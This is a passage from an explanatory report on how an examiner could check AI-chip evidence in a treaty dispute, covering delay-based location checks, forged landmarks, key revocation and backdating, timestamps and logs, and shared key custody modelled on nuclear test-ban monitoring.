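Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the landmark. Light in optical fibre is slower, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 400 kilometres. The chip could be anywhere within that distance of the landmark.

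The examiner should normally use the 600-kilometre limit. The lower figure assumes that the signal went through fibre, but a state could use radio links, which are faster. IAPS warns that this stricter limit would cause problems in routine monitoring, where a chip has to respond quickly enough to show that it is within a given distance. For a distance of 600 kilometres, it would have to respond in 4 milliseconds instead of the 6 that the fibre speed allows. In experiments with real network delays, IAPS found that chips at their declared locations might miss the stricter deadline more than half the time. In an accusation, however, the accuser has to prove where the chip is, so a slow response is only weaker evidence of its location.

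Real answers are often slow because internet traffic takes detours. In one IAPS example, data travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. IAPS also reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 milliseconds gives a radius of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so that measurement cannot rule out any location.

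The measured round-trip time includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, it adds 1,500 kilometres to the strict limit. A landmark could subtract a typical signing time to get a smaller circle, but a forger with a stolen key could then sign on a faster computer and appear closer than they were.

Timing can work well when landmarks are nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested a rented server with a Blackwell B200 GPU, using probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices. A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds to the closest probe put the server within 79 kilometres of it at the speed of light in fibre, or 119 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. Combining 168 probes placed the server within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. In another test, on a machine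 said to be in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the method couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

Anyone can download the B200 measurements from RIPE Atlas using a public reference number, without relying on the researchers' copy. An examiner would want the same independent access to an accuser's measurements. But the probes timed the server's network connection, not an answer signed by the GPU, so the timings alone don't show which GPU was in the server.

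### Why a distant chip cannot look close

The formula gives the accused state some protection because someone can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

Suppose the accuser has genuine GPUs in a warehouse 2,000 kilometres from a landmark in the accused state's capital. A round trip between the GPUs and the landmark takes at least 13.3 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 20 through fibre. If the file contains a genuine 1-millisecond answer to that landmark, whatever signed it was within 150 kilometres of the landmark. The accuser could produce that result only by using a stolen key on a computer near the capital, using a false landmark, or bringing the GPU there.

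The accuser's easiest option may be to bring a few GPUs into the country. It could rent a rack in the capital through a front company and install its own chips there. It could easily plant a dozen chips this way, but would need a data centre to plant 32,000. The reported location would be true, and only the claim about who controlled the chips would be false, so the examiner should find out who rented the space and paid for the electricity.

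The examiner should also ask why chips at a supposedly secret site answered a landmark, since an operator hiding a prohibited run could disconnect them from the outside network. There may be a good explanation, such as a careless operator or an insider, but the accuser should provide it.

Relaying the challenge through a server in the accused state doesn't defeat the formula either, because the answer still has to come from the warehouse and so arrives late. But an IP address lookup would find only the server in the capital, so a file that gives a location "by network address" is much weaker evidence than one that gives round-trip times.

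Relays become useful to an attacker when a landmark accepts slow answers. The landmark's deadline has to be later than the slowest honest answer, and every spare millisecond lets an attacker hide about 100 kilometres of fibre, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips over mobile networks. On an ordinary 5G connection, honest round trips vary from about 27 to 57 milliseconds because the network decides when each device may transmit. A 750-kilometre relay adds less than 1 millisecond to the median. In simulations, a faster type of 5G service reduced the variation to 2.60 milliseconds and let the system reject every attempt to use a 300-kilometre relay. An examiner who sees only "pass" can't tell which case applied, and should ask for the measured times and the deadline.

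Some researchers want to identify the GPU by its physical characteristics as well. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using hardware fingerprints in place of keys, so that a stolen key would not be enough to fake a location. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* argues that its timing fingerprint stops relays, because a substitute machine would have a different fingerprint.

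That argument doesn't rule out a nearby server that answers the network test itself and forwards the fingerprint request to the real GPU thousands of kilometres away. The network test measures milliseconds, but one of the paper's GPU scans takes about 2.5 seconds, which could hide the forwarding delay. To prevent such forwarding, the GPU would have to prove its identity within the timed exchange.

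The protection also fails if software uses an estimate instead of the physical limit. Suppose a program assumes that internet traffic covers only 100 kilometres per millisecond because of detours and congestion. If a chip 1,000 kilometres away on a direct fibre line answers in 10 milliseconds, the program places it 500 kilometres away. IAPS describes how attackers could do this by leasing dark fibre, which is installed but unused cable. It puts the cost at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which any government could afford.

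Delays can also mislead programs that calculate the most likely location. If the accuser slows the answers to some landmarks more than others, the estimate moves towards the landmarks with the smaller added delays. IAPS cites 2010 work by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. That could be enough to make a chip in a neighbouring country appear to be in the accused state. The examiner should ignore the estimated point, redraw the circles from the raw times using the strict limit, and check whether the chip could still be in the neighbouring country.

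### Missed location checks

The same physics makes it easy to cause a failed location check. Anyone who controls part of the network between a chip and a landmark can delay or block the answers without touching the chip, and the chip will appear to have moved or gone silent. An accuser might have that control through a telecoms company, an undersea cable or a hacked router.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a smuggler who adds delay to a chip's answers produces a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps covering the whole world. A false accuser could exploit that suspicion by slowing the answers from lawful chips in Malaysia, noting that the enlarged circle now includes the accused state, and claiming that someone has smuggled the chips there. But a slow answer is equally consistent with the chips never having moved.

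Honest chips also miss checks without any interference. Suppose a landmark sets its deadline so that honest chips meet it 99.9% of the time. If it checks each of 10,000 chips once a day, about ten will fail on an average day. Over 90 days, about 860 chips will miss at least one check, assuming the failures are independent. An accuser could list those chips as "diverted" without inventing any of the failures. *5G CATS* handles this by suspending a chip's work after a missed check and letting it resume when it next passes, because permanently disabling chips after one failure would disable honest ones.

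Chips in storage or transit can't respond to delay checks, which Avellar and Grunewald note work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. Thousands of GPUs might stop responding because their owner sold them, moved them to another building or switched them off.

The pattern of failures can help the examiner distinguish a network problem from the removal of chips. If every chip at a site slows down at the same moment, the examiner should check whether traffic from other computers in the building slowed too. If it did, the network is the likely cause, and a second landmark that uses a different route may get normal responses. If only the GPUs stop responding, it is more likely that they were removed, and someone should visit the site. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise recommends using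 delay checks to generate leads and physical inspections to investigate them.

Under the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, many of the required reports about unconfirmed locations would therefore have innocent causes. An accuser that presents a selection of them should also disclose how often chips at undisputed sites fail the same checks.

### Borders and the placement of landmarks

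A measurement from one landmark proves that a chip is in the accused state only if the entire circle of possible locations around that landmark lies within the state's borders. If the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a 4-millisecond round trip gives a circle of about 1.1 million square kilometres, which is larger than Egypt and would fit inside few countries.

With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. This shows that the chip is in the accused state only if the whole area is inside the border. Landmarks in neighbouring countries can help, but ordinary delays often make their circles too large to be useful. A convincing result usually requires a fast reply from the chip to a landmark inside the accused state.

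Export controls raise the opposite problem of proving that a chip is outside a restricted country. IAPS suggests that a landmark can do this only where the restricted country is farther away than the radius of the circle. The table uses IAPS's approximate distances between pairs of cities to show how quickly a chip would have to answer a landmark in the first city to prove that it is not in the second.

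| Landmark city and city to rule out | Distance | Longest round trip at the strict limit | Longest round trip at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.67 ms | 1 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Qingdao and Seoul | 600 km | 4 ms | 6 ms |

A delay check can rule out a city more easily than a country. Malaysia, for example, is only about a kilometre from Singapore across a strait, and no practical delay check could tell which side a chip was on. In such places the examiner has to use inspections, registration records or other local evidence.

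More landmarks would make the circles smaller. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* could only narrow the location of an older V100 GPU to a radius of 298 kilometres, because the nearest suitable probe was farther away than in the B200 test. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that a worldwide network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little compared with the harm of a wrong finding against a state. Deciding who would run the landmarks in the accused state is harder, because its security services could easily reach them and would have a motive to tamper with them.

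The same measurements can give the accused state an alibi. If a GPU named in the file responded to a neutral landmark near Frankfurt within 1 millisecond on the day of the alleged run, it was within 150 kilometres of that landmark and couldn't have been training a model 2,000 kilometres away at that moment. The accuser would have to argue that someone in Germany was using a copied key, which would also undermine its own reports from that chip.

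### False landmarks

The examiner has to trust both the time a landmark signs or records and the landmark's stated position. Someone who takes over the landmark's server can report 1 millisecond when the answer took 20, and someone who steals its signing key can invent the whole exchange. The accuser could also move the landmark to the warehouse where it keeps the GPUs, while the official list still places the landmark in the accused state's capital.

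Comparing many landmarks reveals some errors. In the B200 test, one of the 169 probes was registered far away but reported an impossibly fast response, probably because its owner had entered the wrong position. Its circle was inconsistent with the others, so the researchers discarded it. But enough false landmarks can defeat this check. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometres.

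A false accuser might need to corrupt only one landmark. Suppose a GPU is in a neighbouring country, 900 kilometres from the accused state's capital. The honest landmarks are far away, and each gives a circle of 3,000 kilometres that includes both the GPU and the capital. A corrupted landmark in the capital then falsely reports that the GPU answered in 1 millisecond. Its small circle fits inside all the others, so comparing them reveals no conflict, and the false location looks more precise than the true one. Adding a hundred landmarks that are just as far away wouldn't change this.

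The examiner needs at least two nearby landmarks with different operators. If the GPU is in the capital, a second landmark 50 kilometres away should also get a fast answer. If no answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the cause could be a network fault, but the accuser can no longer treat the first measurement as established.

The landmarks can also test each other. If one has been moved to a warehouse 2,000 kilometres away, it can't reply to another landmark near its official position in less than 13.3 milliseconds. This test exposes a landmark that has moved, but not one that stays in place and reports false measurements. To detect false measurements, the examiner would have to inspect the server and compare its records with those of the networks that carried the traffic.

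Petrie and colleagues suggest that a landmark could be one of their tamper-resistant devices, which would make false times harder to produce. Someone would still have to confirm the landmark's location. They also describe a version in which the AI chip times the exchange and signs only a conclusion, for example that it is in a permitted area. This protects the owner's privacy but would leave an examiner without the times needed to check the conclusion.

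Rented servers are cheap landmarks, but the examiner has to rely on the cloud company's statement about which data centre the server was in at the time of the check. The examiner should get that statement directly from the company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of delay checks on Nvidia's H100 that used Google's cloud servers.

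Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to set up the landmarks, whereas CSET recommends a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would separate the landmarks from Nvidia's commercial interests, but if the United States were the accuser, one of its own agencies would have approved the operator. The accused state would have better reason to accept times from landmarks that both governments had inspected before the dispute.

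## Revoking keys and dating signatures

A revocation check normally gives a certificate's current status. The examiner also needs to know whether anyone else had the key when the report was signed, which may have been a year ago.

### Lists, queries and trust levels

Android phones sign reports about themselves much as GPUs do, and Google publishes a single list of the phone keys that checkers should no longer trust. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and may give a reason, such as a leaked key or a software flaw. A checker downloads the list and looks up the serial number of every certificate in the report's chain.

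Nvidia answers queries about individual certificates instead. Its status service has covered the H100's device certificates since July 2023, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists "good", "revoked" and "unknown" as the possible answers. Nvidia signs each answer along with the time and a validity period. The sample answer in the documentation, from 11 September 2024, was valid for exactly one day.

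A check can return "revoked" even if nobody stole a key, because Nvidia can also revoke the certificates behind its lists of approved firmware values. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked certificate of this kind means that a version of the driver or start-up firmware is no longer usable and the customer has to switch to another. A genuine report from last spring could fail a check today for this reason alone.

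Intel can withdraw trust in a processor without revoking a certificate. Each report from an Intel server processor includes version numbers for the parts that protect its secrets, and Intel publishes a signed table that gives each combination a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". After fixing a flaw, Intel changes the table, and processors without the fix drop to "OutOfDate". For a report from last year, the examiner should check both the current table and the one in force when the report was made. If the status has dropped since then, the processor had a flaw that might have let someone take its key, even if nobody knew about the flaw at the time.

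This works only for flaws that an update can fix. Chuang and colleagues took keys from "UpToDate" machines. In its notice about the attack, Intel didn't announce any revocations or a change in trust levels.

Finding out when a key was revoked can be difficult. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, an entry in its revocation list needs only a serial number and a status. The format has no field for the date of the revocation or the leak, and Google can remove an entry once the certificate has expired. An examiner who looks up an old key may therefore find no record that it was revoked. Archived copies of the list can help date the revocation. If a key is missing from the copy of 3 May but appears in the copy of 4 May, Google revoked it between the two.

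Nvidia's status service follows a common internet standard, under which a "revoked" answer includes the time of revocation. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verdicts from its verification service contain. For the certificates behind the approved firmware values, they give the expiry date, the status and the reason for any revocation, but not the revocation date. The examiner should therefore query the status service directly for that date.

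A signed status answer saved with the report at the time is better still, though it too can become weaker evidence once its certificate expires. The certificate behind Nvidia's sample answer expired on 31 October 2026. An examiner who receives such an answer now needs other evidence of its age, because anyone who stole the status service's key could sign a "good" answer with any date on it.

### How a thief backdates a report

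Suppose that a thief copies a GPU's device key in June and uses it to fabricate evidence of prohibited training in March.

| Date | Event | Can the examiner see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Date written in the report | Yes, but the thief chose it |
| 1 June | The thief copies the key | No |
| 1 July | The thief signs the report | No |
| 1 September | The manufacturer revokes the certificate | Yes |
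| 1 October | The accuser presents the report | Yes |

The forged report is dated March, so it passes if the examiner compares that date with the key's revocation in September. It would pass even if the examiner knew the exact day of the theft in June. Rejecting everything signed with a revoked key would stop this forgery but also discard the genuine reports the GPU signed in January.

What matters is whether the signing date, *S*, came before the date of the theft, *C*. The examiner usually knows neither, but may be able to put limits on both. If an independent record shows that the report existed by a certain date, *T*, then *S* can't be later than *T*. If the investigation shows that nobody could have copied the key before another date, *C*₀, then *C* can't be earlier than *C*₀. Theft cannot explain the report if

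*S* ≤ *T* < *C*₀ ≤ *C*.

In the example, the forged report was made on 1 July, so no accurate record could show that it existed before the theft on 1 June. A genuine report made in January and recorded the same day would pass.

*C*₀ is often hard to establish. If someone could have copied the key while the GPU was in transit, *C*₀ is the shipping date. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the secret, *C*₀ is the date of manufacture, and no later record can rule out a forgery by someone with access to that copy.

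An expiry date does not stop backdating either, as the theft of Nvidia's code-signing certificates showed in 2022. The two certificates that Lapsus$ leaked were valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Windows could still load drivers signed with the one that expired in 2014, because a Microsoft policy quoted in Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) allowed certificates issued before 29 July 2015 if they led back to an authority Microsoft supported.

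Windows required a timestamp only for certificates issued after that date, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Microsoft presumably exempted older certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Without a timestamp, Windows couldn't distinguish a driver Nvidia signed in 2013 from malware a criminal signed in 2022. Threatpost reported that by 5 March 2022 researchers were sharing ways to search for malware signed with the leaked certificates.

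Revoking the certificates would not have made Windows reject drivers signed with them. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*, the part of Windows that checked drivers' signatures did not enforce revocation or expiry. Later versions of Windows 10 required a stricter type of certificate if the Secure Boot protection was on, so mainly older systems were at risk.

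### Independent timestamps

A timestamping service can show that a report existed by a certain date. The holder sends the service only a hash of the report, and the service adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The service never sees the report, so an accuser collecting evidence secretly could get a timestamp the same day without revealing anything about the report's source.

Years later, the examiner recomputes the digest and compares it with the one the service signed. If they match, the report existed when the service signed the digest. If the report also contains a public random number from the previous day, the chip must have signed the report between the number's release and the service's signature.

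A timestamp doesn't stop a thief who already has the key from forging new reports. The thief in the example could sign a false report on 1 July, date it 1 July and get an accurate timestamp within the hour. Timestamps protect only against forgeries dated before the theft, so they help most with old reports and very little with those from the weeks before an accusation.

A dishonest timestamping service, a government that can give it orders, or someone who steals its key can put a March date on a digest from July. The accuser should therefore get timestamps from services in several countries, preferably including a service that the accused state trusts. It should also get them early, because an honest service won't backdate them. A timestamp obtained only on the day the accuser presents its file does almost nothing to rule out forgery.

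### Append-only logs

An append-only log makes a false date harder to insert because many people can keep copies of the record. Each time a chip signs a report, the chip's owner or a monitoring body sends the report's digest to the log. The log's operator hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest, the root hash, covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes the root hash at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. Changing or removing an old entry would change the root hash, and anyone who had kept an earlier root hash could detect the change.

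An examiner can check one report without a copy of the whole log. For a log of *n* entries, the operator provides about log₂ *n* digests, which the examiner combines with the report to recompute the root hash. If 32,000 GPUs each send one report a day for 90 days, the log holds 2.88 million entries. The proof for each entry needs 22 digests of 32 bytes, or 704 bytes.

In the example, the thief would need an entry from March for a report that did not exist until July. The operator could rewrite the log to include one, but the new root hashes would conflict with the old ones. A dishonest operator might instead keep two versions of the log from the start and show a different one to each state. To prevent this, independent witnesses in several countries should compare the root hashes they receive and sign those that agree.

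A report's absence from the log can also count against it, provided that logging is compulsory. Suppose that, under a treaty, a report counts as evidence only if its digest reached the log within 24 hours of signing. An unlogged report dated March can then be rejected immediately. Without such a rule, the accuser can say that nobody logged it.

If each entry also identifies the chip, the owner can watch for reports the chip didn't make and complain long before any accusation, but everyone else can see which chips are active. A log that contains only digests reveals less but gives the owner no warning.

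A log entry, like a timestamp, does not show that the report is true. A thief can log a false report on the day of signing, and so can the owner of a genuine chip that signed false data. An accuser could also prepare 20 versions of a story, log a digest of each, and later reveal only the version that best fits events. The examiner should ask who submitted the entry and require the accuser to disclose the files behind every other entry it logged in the same period.

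### Signing keys that the chip erases

A chip can also protect its earlier signatures by using a forward-secure signature scheme, in which the public key stays the same but the chip replaces its secret key at regular intervals and erases the old one. Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a practical scheme of this kind in 1999.

A simple version uses a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The chip starts with a random secret *x*₁ and each day computes the next one:

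*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*x*ᵢ).

The chip derives that day's signing key from *x*ᵢ, then erases both at midnight. A thief who copies the secret on 1 June can calculate the keys for 2 June and every later day, but would have to reverse *H* to get the key for 31 May. The thief in the example therefore couldn't sign a report with the chip's key for 10 March, although a forged report dated 10 June would still pass.

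The checker needs to know which public key belongs to which day. Before the chip leaves the factory, it can calculate all its future public keys and combine their digests into one root hash, as a log does. Ten years of daily keys is about 3,650 keys, which fit in a tree of 4,096 entries. Each signature needs 12 extra digests, or 384 bytes, to show that its key belongs to the stated day.

The scheme depends on the chip changing its key on time. A GPU that sits in a warehouse without power from March to July still has its March key when someone switches it on. An administrator who controls the chip's clock can keep the old key in use by holding the clock back. The scheme also fails if anyone kept a copy of *x*₁, because that person can calculate every key the chip will ever have. A thief who copied a later secret before delivery can forge reports for the entire time the buyer owns the chip.

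Nvidia's GPUs don't have this protection, even though their attestation keys change with some firmware updates. The fused secret and the device key behind them never change, so a thief who copies those can still sign a report with any date.

Short-lived certificates now give Android phones part of the benefit. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes how each phone generates its own keys and regularly asks Google to certify new ones. The certificates generally last up to two months. A thief who copies a phone's current attestation key can't convincingly date a report outside the period when the key's certificate is valid, so they can backdate it by weeks rather than years. A GPU maker could use short-lived certificates too, but it would have to issue new ones to every GPU several times a year, including those in data centres that refuse outside connections.

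### How quickly companies have revoked keys

In Android's older system, a leaked key can remain useful until Google discovers the leak and revokes the key, which Google says it usually does within several days of the discovery. It finds leaks by studying attestation data, searching social media and other public sites, and taking reports from researchers. It may wait longer if many phones are affected or if it can securely give them new keys first.

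The delay before discovery is harder to measure. Owners of modified phones buy leaked keys to make their devices pass as unmodified. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from a company that makes attestation-checking software, relays community reports that traded keys often last a few days to a couple of weeks, but warns readers to treat these reports as anecdotal. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that Licel spots misused keys two months earlier on average, but Licel sells access to that information.

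These delays are short because many people use a traded key, and Google can see it turn up in too many places. A state could keep a stolen key unused until it needed a few thousand reports for one accusation, and until then the manufacturer would have nothing to discover.

Revocation can also harm people who did nothing wrong. In November 2024 TechIssuesToday reported that Google was revoking leaked keys and that ordinary owners whose phones relied on those keys could lose access to important apps. *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (Google, 2024) records an Android security incident, from 18 October to 7 November, in which some phones failed Google's integrity checks. It does not name the cause, so the two events may not be connected.

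On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, a standard for recording where images come from (Nikon, 2025). The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. About two weeks later, Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every image-signing certificate it had issued.

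Revocation took two weeks for one Nikon camera model, although the flaw was known and the service had been running for only eight days when Nikon confirmed the problem. The camera had used its own key, which nobody had stolen, to sign images that did not come from its sensor, including an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

The suspension stopped new certificates, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera could go on signing images as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service. Even after the revocation, public checking tools accepted Horshack's images because they did not check for revocations by default. When he forced that check, the images failed. Before relying on a checking tool's results, an examiner should test it on a report known to come from a revoked key.

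Nikon's decision also deprived honest photographers of evidence, because the company told them they could no longer use the credentials on their images as proof of origin. *Aegon* (2026), a proposal for recording how AI agents use web content, has the opposite rule, under which receipts that the system has already verified remain valid if Google revokes a phone's key. This preserves honest records, but also any forgery that passed verification between the key's theft and its revocation. The examiner can keep chip reports independently dated before *C*₀ and look for other evidence about the rest.

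### Revoking one chip, a batch or a root

The damage from revoking a certificate depends on how many chips share it. Suppose an accusation names 32,000 GPUs, each with one report a day for 90 days, and 8,000 of them come from a production batch of 100,000 GPUs covered by one of the manufacturer's intermediate certificates.

| Certificate revoked | GPUs affected worldwide | Named GPUs affected | Reports in doubt |
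|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's device certificate | 1 | 1 | 90 (0.003%) |
| The batch's intermediate certificate | 100,000 | 8,000 | 720,000 (25%) |
| The root | Every GPU under that root | 32,000 | 2,880,000 (100%) |

Independent dates would reduce the figures in the last column. If half the reports in the batch had reached a log before the key could have been stolen, only 360,000 would be in doubt.

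Revoking a single GPU's certificate does little harm to the rest of the evidence, but may be permanent for the GPU. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for secure computing on small devices, notes that a compromised secret cannot be replaced if it is stored in fuses and the chip has no spare fuses. A secret in battery-backed memory could be erased and rewritten. Nvidia's device key is in fuses, so the owner of a revoked GPU might never be able to attest with it again.

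Older Android phones share attestation keys in large groups, so one leaked key could cast doubt on every phone in its group. Google required this sharing so that apps couldn't use the key to track a phone. One accepted arrangement was a separate key for every 100,000 phones of a model. Under the newer system, Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting any others.

Revoking a root is slower because it has no certificate above it. Everyone who checks reports has to remove the old root from their software and install a new one. In its planned replacement of the Android root, for example, Google asked developers to add the new root by January 2026, began using it in February and meant to move all phones on the newer system to it by 10 April. Older phones cannot change their factory keys, so they still depend on the old root.

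If its root key were compromised, a GPU maker would have to choose between leaving the key in use and cutting off every older device, including those of customers who rely on attestation to protect medical or financial data. It would probably hesitate, particularly since the certificate authority DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its breach becoming public.

### Who controls revocation

The manufacturer normally decides whether and when to revoke a certificate. If its government is the accuser, the company could learn that someone had stolen a key and keep reporting the certificate as "good" until the examiner has ruled. It would have a respectable reason for the delay, since Google openly considers the number of affected phones when deciding on revocation. A manufacturer that favoured the accused state could instead revoke keys on a weak pretext, which would cast doubt on genuine reports.

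The examiner should find out when the manufacturer first heard of the problem and when it acted. Nvidia's certificate website has a page for reporting a compromise (Nvidia 2023). Anyone who reports a stolen key should keep a timestamped copy of the message. If Nvidia received a credible report in August and still gave the certificate's status as "good" in December, it has to explain the four-month delay.

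A public list makes it harder to give different people different answers, because everyone can download it and compare copies. Nvidia's query service offers less protection. Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 queries would require an access key linked to an account, so the company can tell which account is asking about which certificate. It could in principle give the examiner a different answer from other customers. To check for this, the examiner can ask people in several countries to query the same certificates on the same day and compare the signed answers. Mixing the named GPUs with unrelated ones would also make it harder for the company to work out which ones the examiner is interested in.

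The accused state could also benefit from a revocation. If it had broken the treaty, it could cheaply extract a key from one of its own Intel servers, leak it and claim that a forger had signed the incriminating reports. If the examiner rejected every report signed with a revoked key, a violator could invalidate the evidence against it whenever it liked.

A state that claims theft should therefore give details that the examiner can check, including which keys were copied, roughly when, and who had access to the machines. A complaint made to the manufacturer before the accusation is much more convincing than one made the week after. The number of keys matters too. One leaked GPU key could explain 90 of the 2.88 million reports in the example, but to disown all of them the state would have to explain how 32,000 keys were lost or how the manufacturer was compromised.

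While the examiner investigates, a temporary status like Google's "suspended" is fairer to both sides than an immediate revocation, because it warns other users but leaves open whether the theft happened. The manufacturer could also record every suspension and revocation in an append-only log, so that neither government would have to rely on the company's word for the dates. The log would not show how long the manufacturer had known about a theft before recording it.

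## Sharing custody of keys so that no state can sign alone

An accused state has little reason to trust signing keys that belong to a company in the accuser's country, however well the company guards them. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, faced a similar problem in the early 1970s when it was designing seismic stations to check a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The stations would be in the Soviet Union and send their readings to the United States, and each government expected the other to cheat.

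### From a shared key to a public one

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on the problem for nearly two decades. His *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988) explains that the United States had to know that nobody had altered the readings, while the Soviet Union had to be able to read everything that left the station, because an encrypted message could have carried intelligence along with the seismic data.

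Public-key signatures were not yet publicly known in 1972, so Simmons and two colleagues designed a compromise that used a secret key held only by the station and the United States. The station would condense each block of readings into a short code, encrypt the code with the key, and send it alongside the unencrypted readings. The Soviet Union would receive the key later, once the station had switched to a new one, and could then check that the code contained no other information. If the key changed often, the Soviet Union would wait little longer than a signal takes to make a round trip by satellite.

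This stopped the Soviet Union from forging readings, but the United States could still forge them. When two parties share a key, either could have written a message authenticated with it. In a conference poster on protecting data from test-ban inspections, Mukhortova notes that digital signatures, unlike shared-key codes, offer non-repudiation, which means that the signer can't later deny having signed.

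Public-key signatures removed the wait because the station could sign with a secret key and the Soviet Union could check each message with the public key before letting it leave the country. If anyone tampered with the equipment, it would destroy the secret key.

But the United States had installed that secret key, so it could forge a report of a Soviet explosion, and the Soviet Union could dismiss a genuine report as forged. Simmons thought this was acceptable if the United States meant to respond alone, for example by leaving the treaty, because then it had to convince only itself. To persuade the United Nations, it needed a system in which it couldn't forge messages. An accuser who brings chip reports to an examiner likewise needs a system in which it couldn't have forged them.

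### Three signatures from one borehole

Simmons's group considered building one key from three secret parts, which would come from the United States, the Soviet Union and an arbiter. They gave up the idea because of practical difficulties over who could trust the equipment. Instead, each party would put its own signing device in the station, with a secret key that only that party knew. The devices would sign in turn. If *m* is the reading, the order might be:

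*s*₁ = Sign(*sk*(US), *m*)

*s*₂ = Sign(*sk*(USSR), *s*₁)

*s*₃ = Sign(*sk*(arbiter), *s*₂).

Everyone would have all three public keys and would accept a reading only if all three signatures were valid.

This design also prevents a party from disowning evidence by publishing its key. With a single signature, the key holder could do so and claim that anyone could have signed the incriminating message. If the Soviet Union published its key under the three-signature design, a forger would still need the other two. If the Soviet Union and the arbiter conspired, they would lack the American key, so the United States could still tell which readings were real. If all the other parties conspired against the United States, it would still know the truth but couldn't prove it to outsiders.

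In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons wrote that "a complete technical solution is in hand". The paper assumes that a suitable monitoring system exists and that the only way to cheat is to manipulate its data. If a faulty or rigged seismometer reported an explosion that never happened, the report would still receive three valid signatures. Assuming a suitable monitoring system is hard to defend for AI chips, because the company that makes the chip also designs the part that measures and reports on it.

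### Who holds the keys in nuclear monitoring today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures for the network and authentication at every critical station. Another Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, warned that the international data centre might be a single point of failure.

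The stations now sign their data with keys that their operators help to set up. In April 2026, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. Station operators usually work for institutions in the host country. A host that copied its station's key could replace incriminating readings with ones that show no explosion, although stations in other countries might still record it. A foreign accuser would find it harder to get that key, but could try to obtain a false certificate from the CTBTO.

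*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* (Crawford and Chadwick) describes how one monitoring body tried to prevent this. The paper doesn't name the body, but its underground, underwater and atmospheric sensors strongly suggest the CTBTO. The system's designers took false accusations seriously, and the paper gives the example of a government that uses data from a chemical or nuclear accident in a rival's territory as evidence of hostile military activity.

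The designers considered a threshold signature, which divides a signing key into *n* shares so that any *m* holders can sign together but a smaller group can't. They dropped it because nobody had a practical version for the signature algorithm that several member states wanted. Researchers had also shown that, in some schemes of the time, a dishonest participant could manipulate key creation and learn the whole key.

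They used an office procedure instead. A team at the station watches the equipment generate its key pair and sends a signed message with the public key to a central office. At least *m* of *n* officers there have to approve the request before a server issues the certificate, so one corrupt officer can't certify a false station. But the server signs with an ordinary, undivided key, so an intruder who controlled the server might not need the officers' approval, as the DigiNotar breach showed.

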